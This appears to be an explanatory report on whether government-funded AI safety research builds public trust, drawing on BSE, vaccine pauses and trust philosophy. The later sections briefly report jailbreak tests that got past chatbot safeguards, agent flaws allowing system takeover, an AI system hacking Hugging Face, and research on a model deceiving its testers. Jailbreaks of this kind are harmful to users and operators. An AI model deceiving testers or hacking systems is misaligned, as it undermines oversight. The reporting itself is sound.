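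His main evidence is a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. He says she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the story was useful and kept telling it than that they planned it in secret.

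*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the distraction argument premise by premise. It offers a simpler causal explanation for part of the argument, which is that ChatGPT set off the rush of investment and this made people more worried about existential risk. It also points out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that threaten their brands.

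Kayser-Bril presents no data on public opinion, so his article cannot show that people have noticed the strategy or resent it. In his tobacco example, saying "more research is needed" was a way of putting off rules. He does not apply the example to governments, but a government that announces money for AI safety research while postponing legislation may remind people of it, particularly since Americans in the AI Policy Institute's polls preferred mandatory rules to research.

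The claim that a long-term focus alienates the public comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they surveyed AI researchers around the world and analysed 4,260 responses. Only about 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). When researchers chose from a list of negative effects, their top three matched those of the British public: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

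O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that a debate dominated by a few powerful voices may add to public alienation and discourage people from taking part. This is plausible, because a minister who speaks mainly about extinction would not address the main worries of either the public or the researchers. But the survey did not measure alienation or sample the public.

The 3% also leaves out people for whom extinction was the second-biggest worry, because the question allowed only one answer. The researchers counted related answers separately, including alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these make up to a tenth of the answers, about the same share as malicious use. Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited responded, and the survey took place in mid-2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

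Concern about long-term risk might distract governments even if it does not distract the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not measure where money, expertise and regulators' attention go. Voters can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a ministry with a fixed budget has to fund a new research programme by cutting something else. People harmed by a biased system might reasonably trust Britain's institute less because it does not focus on bias, however good its work on other risks.

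Defenders of a long-term focus reply that a society cannot prepare for a danger it has not looked for. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. Safeguards also take time to develop. If one takes six years and the danger will arrive in eight, a government that waits for the first visible harm starts about six years too late. The Lords committee gave this side some support too, saying that catastrophic risks were unlikely but that nobody could rule them out, and noting the lack of early-warning indicators.

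This is a strong case for scanning early, but "the only way to be ready" overstates it, because some preparations, such as a legal power to withdraw any faulty AI system, help against dangers that nobody has foreseen. Like Price's 2016 submission, the argument is about preparedness, not public trust.

### What horizon scanning puts in front of people

Laboratory research on AI safety usually produces a result about a particular system. For example, a team finds that a model gives dangerous advice under certain conditions, and may publish a way to prevent this in the same paper. Horizon scanning produces lists, rankings and scenarios of what might go wrong. It is only useful if it identifies risks early, when there is often no remedy to report.

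*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one such list, covering 24 risks and drawing on 272 experts. When the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the centralisation of power and 22% disinformation. No risk came close to a majority. Policymakers can use a ranking like this to decide what to study first, but ordinary readers may mainly notice how many risks there are and that the experts disagree about which is worst.

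There is reason to expect horizon scanning to alarm people more than laboratory research does, because it signals danger and, for now, has hardly any safeguard effect to offset that. Scans also cover opportunities, but a balanced report could still leave people gloomier if bad news affects them two to three times as much as good news, as it did in the American framing experiment. Nobody in that experiment saw both articles, so combining the two effects is only a guess.

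A scan can also look wrong even when its probabilities are accurate. If it correctly gives each of 20 risks a one-in-ten chance of happening within a decade, about 18 of them will not happen. People may forgive one honest false alarm, as in White and Eiser's experiment, but they may be less forgiving of 18.

Some features of horizon scanning should make it less alarming. A permanent body that scans every field, from antibiotics to volcanoes, would exist whether or not AI was dangerous, so people can infer little from its work on AI. They could infer more from a special AI unit that ministers set up a week after an alarming speech. The long-term body that Price proposed might also worry people less than a five-year list, since Choi found in 2023 that people perceived more risk when researchers described AI's effects as near than when they described them as far off.

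The style of a scan could matter too. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, which looks at foresight in global health, distinguishes "strong" stories about AI, such as superintelligence or a sweeping transformation of society, from "weak" ones about specific applications. Regulators can check a weak story, such as a warning that a program for reading X-rays could miss tumours in patients unlike those it was trained on. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that concrete harms grip people more than abstract ones, so a scan written this way could be more useful to officials and more worrying to patients.

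None of the experiments described here gave people a horizon-scanning report and then measured their trust in AI. The prediction that such reports alarm people more than laboratory research does comes from studies of headlines, mock articles and advice about phones. Any effect is probably limited for now, because few people outside government and universities read these reports unless a newspaper picks out the most frightening item.

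## When official reassurance fails

A government that funds safety research to calm people has a motive to make the results sound more comforting than they are. Britain's handling of mad cow disease (BSE) is the best-known example of this going wrong. The case is an analogy to AI and mostly concerns official statements, but publicly funded research also played an important part.

### What ministers said about beef

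Government vets identified BSE in British cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Later that year the government banned the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Ministers often repeated Southwood's conclusion but seldom mentioned his warning.

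In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. People had eaten sheep with scrapie, a related disease, for centuries without apparent harm, and experts hoped BSE would be equally harmless. But scrapie was not known to infect cats, so the cat's death suggested that BSE might behave differently. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely.

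The judge Lord Phillips later led a public inquiry into the affair. According to extracts from its report in The Telegraph, Acheson avoided the question that the cat had raised and did not explain that he considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the risky organs. In 1995 inspectors found that slaughterhouses had left pieces of spinal cord attached to some carcasses.

That December, Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. On 20 March 1996 he told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in unusually young people, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Beef sales fell by roughly 40% almost at once, and the European Union banned exports of British beef within a week. The new form of CJD has since killed 178 people in Britain.

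A government-funded unit in Edinburgh, set up in 1990 to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD, identified the ten cases. The unit did the job it was funded to do, and its findings discredited what ministers had been saying for six years.

According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But it had been so anxious to prevent alarm that it seemed to "sedate" the public, and Phillips called its campaign of reassurance a mistake. He also found that officials had not told the people enforcing the ban on risky organs that lives might depend on it, so the enforcers had less reason to be strict. Reassurance may therefore have made beef more dangerous as well as damaging trust. Dorrell expressed regret for his statement, according to BBC's *Ministers 'misled'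 public on BSE* (2000).

Phillips concluded that people felt betrayed and had less confidence in what the government said about risk. Beef regained much of its market within a few years, helped by lower prices and a ban on meat from older cattle. The British seem to have regained trust in beef sooner than in ministers, though nobody tracked both with the same questions.

BSE is famous because the reassurance turned out to be wrong. If the disease had never infected anyone, few people would remember Gummer's burger, and some would cite his calm as good risk management. The case is therefore no guide to how often reassurance fails. It does help explain why failure can be so damaging, because a minister who leaves out the experts' doubts cannot later say that the public knew about them.

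A minister could easily repeat Acheson's omission with AI. Suppose an institute finds that a chatbot is safe as long as the company's filters work. The minister might shorten this to "The institute has found this chatbot safe", which is more comforting but would become false as soon as someone got around the filters.

### Whether a strong denial backfires

Ministers might have lost less trust if they had said that the risk was probably small. In a 2013 study, which BPS Research Digest (2012) described when it first appeared online, Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse tested whether such moderate wording works better. They asked 115 people to imagine that a paediatrician had advised vaccinating their baby against an invented disease. Participants read claims from the internet that the vaccine was dangerous, followed by denials. Half read weak denials, such as that there was only sporadic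 evidence for a claim, and half read strong ones, such as that there was none.

People given the strong denials thought the vaccine was riskier, and were less willing to vaccinate, than people given the weak ones. In a second experiment with 119 people, this happened when the denials came from a drug company but not when they came from a government health department, which participants trusted more.

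The result fits the BSE story, but it is fragile. Both experiments compared strong denials with weak ones, so they cannot show that reassurance is worse than silence. If people were split evenly among the second experiment's four versions, the finding about drug companies depends on about 60 people. A comparison that small can reliably detect only a large effect (roughly 0.7 standard deviations). Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

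*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) reported that a leaflet setting vaccine myths beside the facts made people believe the myths more a week later. The researchers argued that repeating a myth makes it familiar, and familiar claims seem true. The study had 120 participants, and the researchers found the same pattern in a later study of 60 parents. Several similar findings have not held up when researchers repeated the studies.

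Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain. They replaced single questions with sets of seven, because answers to one question are less reliable, and added a version that listed the myths without any facts, which should have backfired most. No version increased belief in the myths, immediately or a week later, and the leaflet with myths and facts reduced it. Kathryn Haglin likewise failed to reproduce Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's well-known finding that correcting a myth about the flu vaccine made worried people less willing to be vaccinated.

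These failures concern explanations other than Betsch and Sachse's, so they do not refute the finding about strong denials. But that finding is surprising and comes from two small experiments, so the failures are a good reason to doubt it until someone replicates it.

Officials need not always sound uncertain, because doing so can also lower trust. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under political pressure, replaced a firm statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one stressing that scientists could not rule out a link. Robert Böhm, Betsch and two colleagues tested the effect of the change on 2,989 American adults. According to LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*, people who read the new statement thought side effects more likely, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted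 the CDC less.

The doubt in that statement was unjustified, because researchers have studied vaccines and autism for decades. University of Erfurt's *US health authority increases vaccination and scientific scepticism* quotes Betsch as saying that officials should communicate uncertainty in a way that matches the evidence. For BSE in 1990, that would have meant saying more about what scientists did not know. The same is true of long-term AI risk now, because a minister has far less evidence to support a firm denial than there is on vaccines.

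### A vaccine pause in full view

In April 2021 American officials responded to a possible vaccine risk with public caution, not the kind of reassurance British ministers had given about beef. On 13 April they recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine because six of the nearly seven million people who had received it had developed a rare kind of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about clots. Supporters thought this visible caution would build confidence in vaccines, while critics thought it would frighten people away from all of them.

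The pause sharply reduced demand for the J&J vaccine itself. SurveyMonkey's *Demand for J&J vaccine plummets, but vaccine confidence holds mostly steady* reported that among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to be vaccinated, the share who would accept it fell from 46% to 17% in a week.

Most surveys found no comparable change in attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines in general. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, used a large Census Bureau survey and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness. Another team interviewed the same 1,143 unvaccinated people before and during the pause, so a change in who answered cannot explain its finding that attitudes were stable, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes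 toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021).

The critics looked at vaccinations instead of opinions. First doses fell sharply around the time of the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributed the drop to a shortage of eager people left to vaccinate. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) replied that vaccination had been speeding up among the young until the pause, then fell among young and old alike. If willing people were running out, the drop should have come later for the young.

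In a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week, or 11 million by mid-June, and led to perhaps 500 deaths. These figures depend on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. Kohler found a similar reduction for every manufacturer's vaccine and took it as a sign that the worry had spread. But a general shortage of people willing to be vaccinated would also have reduced demand for every brand.

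Europe allows a better comparison because some countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine over similar clots in March 2021 and others did not. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, found no significant difference in later vaccination between the two groups of countries. This finding makes an effect as large as Kohler's less plausible, though it concerns another vaccine and other countries.

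The United States survey that comes closest to measuring trust in an institution is by Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*. They gave people a short description of the problem and asked how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. The answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC:

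| | Trust in the safety system rose | Trust in the safety system fell |
|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the CDC | 46.6% | 13.3% |
| People who did not trust the CDC | 19.1% | 51.6% |

The same news reassured one group about as much as it put off the other. Overall, 34% reported more trust, 40% no change and about 26% less, so the safeguard effect slightly outweighed its opposite. Anna and Carla, in the imaginary case, were similarly divided when they drew opposite conclusions from the same funding announcement.

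However, people may be poor judges of what changed their minds. In the same survey, 43% of unvaccinated respondents said the information made them less willing to have the other main type of Covid-19 vaccine, but hesitancy did not jump, as it should have if the information had put off that many. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant had been rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off. Some rise was inevitable because willing people leave the unvaccinated group when they get vaccinated. If 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and ten of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share goes from 60% to 67% without anyone changing their mind.

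Vague wording seems to have added to the alarm. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* tested how people understood the CDC's web page, which mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. According to the University of Washington's summary of the results, 58% of the 557 participants guessed that there had been at least 100 cases. Officials could have corrected this by stating the actual number, which was six.

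Reassurance can also work. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) used a survey that was already under way in and around Luxembourg when the European Medicines Agency declared AstraZeneca's vaccine safe on 18 March 2021. Willingness to be vaccinated had been falling steeply, but people who answered just after the statement were substantially more willing than those who answered just before. Most countries resumed using the vaccine at once, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the agency's statement from the effect of that decision. Unlike Acheson in 1990, the agency spoke after examining the cases that had alarmed people.

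Several independent teams have therefore found that a short, visible safety pause does little lasting harm to general confidence, which makes this finding better established than any of the backfire effects. It is much less certain whether such a pause raises trust in the regulator. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviewed 12 studies of the two vaccines and concluded that too few had examined trust in regulators to say.

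### When a government institute publishes a flaw

State AI institutes have also publicly reported faults in products that people were using. In May 2024, Britain's institute published test results for five publicly available language models. The testers got past the safeguards of all five with simple techniques, and some models gave harmful answers even when no one tried to get past their safeguards. The institute did not name the models.

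The *Guardian* led its report with how easily people could bypass popular chatbots' safeguards, and included the companies' descriptions of their own safety testing. The account was fair, but readers couldn't learn from it which chatbots to avoid or whether anybody had fixed the problem. When officials pause a vaccine, people at least learn which one to question, and its use stops during the investigation.

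The American centre did name the developer when it tested models from China's DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The test may have been sound, but readers who distrusted the administration had an obvious reason to dismiss it as trade policy.

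Also in September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one working day. People could therefore learn of the danger and the remedy together, which should favour the safeguard effect. But the story seems to have attracted little attention, perhaps because the danger had already passed.

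Nobody appears to have measured how any of these publications affected trust. If the vaccine pause is a guide, publishing a serious fault would reduce trust in the named product far more than trust in AI in general. When the institute withholds the product's name, it protects the company but invites people to suspect every chatbot.

### Promising safety and promising to look

A minister who funds AI safety research can promise that the research will make AI safe, or that the researchers will look for dangers and publish what they find. The first promise is more comforting when it is made, but much easier to break.

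Suppose there is a 40% chance each year of an AI failure serious enough to make the national news, and that research cuts this to 20%. The chance of at least one such failure within five years would fall from 92% to 67%. A government that had promised safety would probably look wrong within five years, even though the research it funded had succeeded in halving the annual risk. Slovic found that bad events tend to lower trust more than good ones raise it, so the years without a failure might not restore the trust lost in a year with one.

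An institute that promises to look for faults and report them can keep that promise even when a system fails. If it had already warned of that kind of fault, the failure even supports its claim to competence. Concealing a fault would break the promise, but the institute can avoid that, whereas it cannot prevent every accident at a company it does not control. White and Eiser's experiments, in which people punished a hidden mistake much more than an admitted one, suggest that the public would recognise the difference between failure and concealment.

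The second promise, to tell the public what the institute discovers, still carries some risk. An institute that repeatedly misses serious faults will seem incompetent however honest it is. It should also promise no more disclosure than its agreements with companies allow. And people who want to know whether they can rely on a chatbot may be disappointed by "we will tell you what we discover."

The Phillips report said that governments should be open about uncertainty and trust the public to respond sensibly. Governments can do this and still act before they are certain. "Uncertainty can justify action," the report said, in a passage quoted by The Independent. The ban on risky organs was a good precaution for this reason, but it would have been better if ministers had explained why they needed it.

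### Whether more trust is the right aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to the minister's goal itself. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later work, she argued that we should want well-placed trust, where people trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not, and that it makes no sense to want more trust in general. People who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, for example, trusted him too much.

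For O'Neill, somebody deserves trust in a particular matter if they are competent, honest and reliable in it. A person may trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the school bus. Because other people decide whether to give their trust, an institution cannot simply "rebuild" it, but it can be trustworthy and give people evidence they can understand and check. Publishing a lot of information is not enough if hardly anyone can judge it.

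Businesses have drawn the same lesson from their own scandals. A contributor from the bank Citi writes in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* that companies cannot demand trust even if they think they deserve it. The Personal Finance Society's *Public trust in insurance* calls it "often worse than useless" for an organisation to announce its own trustworthiness, because people wonder why it needs to.

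By O'Neill's argument, public spending on AI safety succeeds when it helps people trust good systems and distrust poor ones. Imagine two programs that help doctors read scans, one excellent and one poor, each trusted by 50 doctors out of 100. An advertising campaign raises both figures to 60, so ten more doctors now rely on a poor program. If an honest test report instead moves the figures to 80 for the excellent program and 20 for the poor one, patients are much better off. Average trust is still 50, however, so an opinion poll about "trust in AI" would show no benefit from the research.

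A minister could reply that too little trust also does harm. Parents who refuse a safe vaccine put their children at risk, and a hospital that rejects an excellent program will miss some tumours. O'Neill can accept this, because such distrust is misplaced. She objects only to trying to raise trust before finding out whether the product deserves it. A harder objection to answer is that most people will never read a test report. They have to judge the institute instead, often by rough signs such as who pays it and whether it has ever embarrassed its funder.

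### Warnings that safety work removes

Some people who worry about AI taking control from humans object that safety research may work well enough to make people complacent.

Supporters of this argument compare public concern to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and voters more aware of the risk, so they work harder on safety. That work prevents failures, awareness fades, and the effort falls back. If so, a grant that prevents minor failures partly replaces safety work that those failures would have prompted. It may also delay the shock that would have persuaded governments to pass strict laws or sign a treaty. When an AI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the incident gave companies stronger commercial reasons to spend on security. Supporters think that similar incidents could lead governments to act.

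This makes the slow safeguard effect a problem. If people trust AI more because it fails less often, they may also ask for less protection against failures that have not happened yet.

The argument assumes that small failures are common before a catastrophe and resemble it enough to serve as a warning. It also assumes that the research that prevents these failures does little to prevent the catastrophe, since otherwise the research would be worth having anyway. Finally, it assumes that people learn more from accidents than from published tests, and that governments would respond to the shock with good rules in time. These last two assumptions are especially doubtful. The cat that died in 1990 was a clear warning about BSE, but officials responded with more reassurance.

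Much safety research also produces warnings. A laboratory that shows how a model deceives its testers gives governments a reason to act before anyone outside the laboratory is harmed. Supporters of the argument partly accept this, since they see value in demonstrating problems. Their objection also does not apply to research on aligning much more advanced systems or on verifying treaties, which does little to hide present failures.

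They are much less convincing when they suggest that companies might hold back some methods of controlling AI until models become more dangerous, so that warning signs can appear first. People would be harmed in the meantime, and the political response might never come. If the public found out that a funder had knowingly left a protection unused, the damage to trust would probably be worse than after BSE, when the government at least believed what it was saying. Aviation has a better way to preserve warning signs. Pilots and controllers report near misses, and investigators publish what went wrong, so the industry can learn from them before a crash happens.
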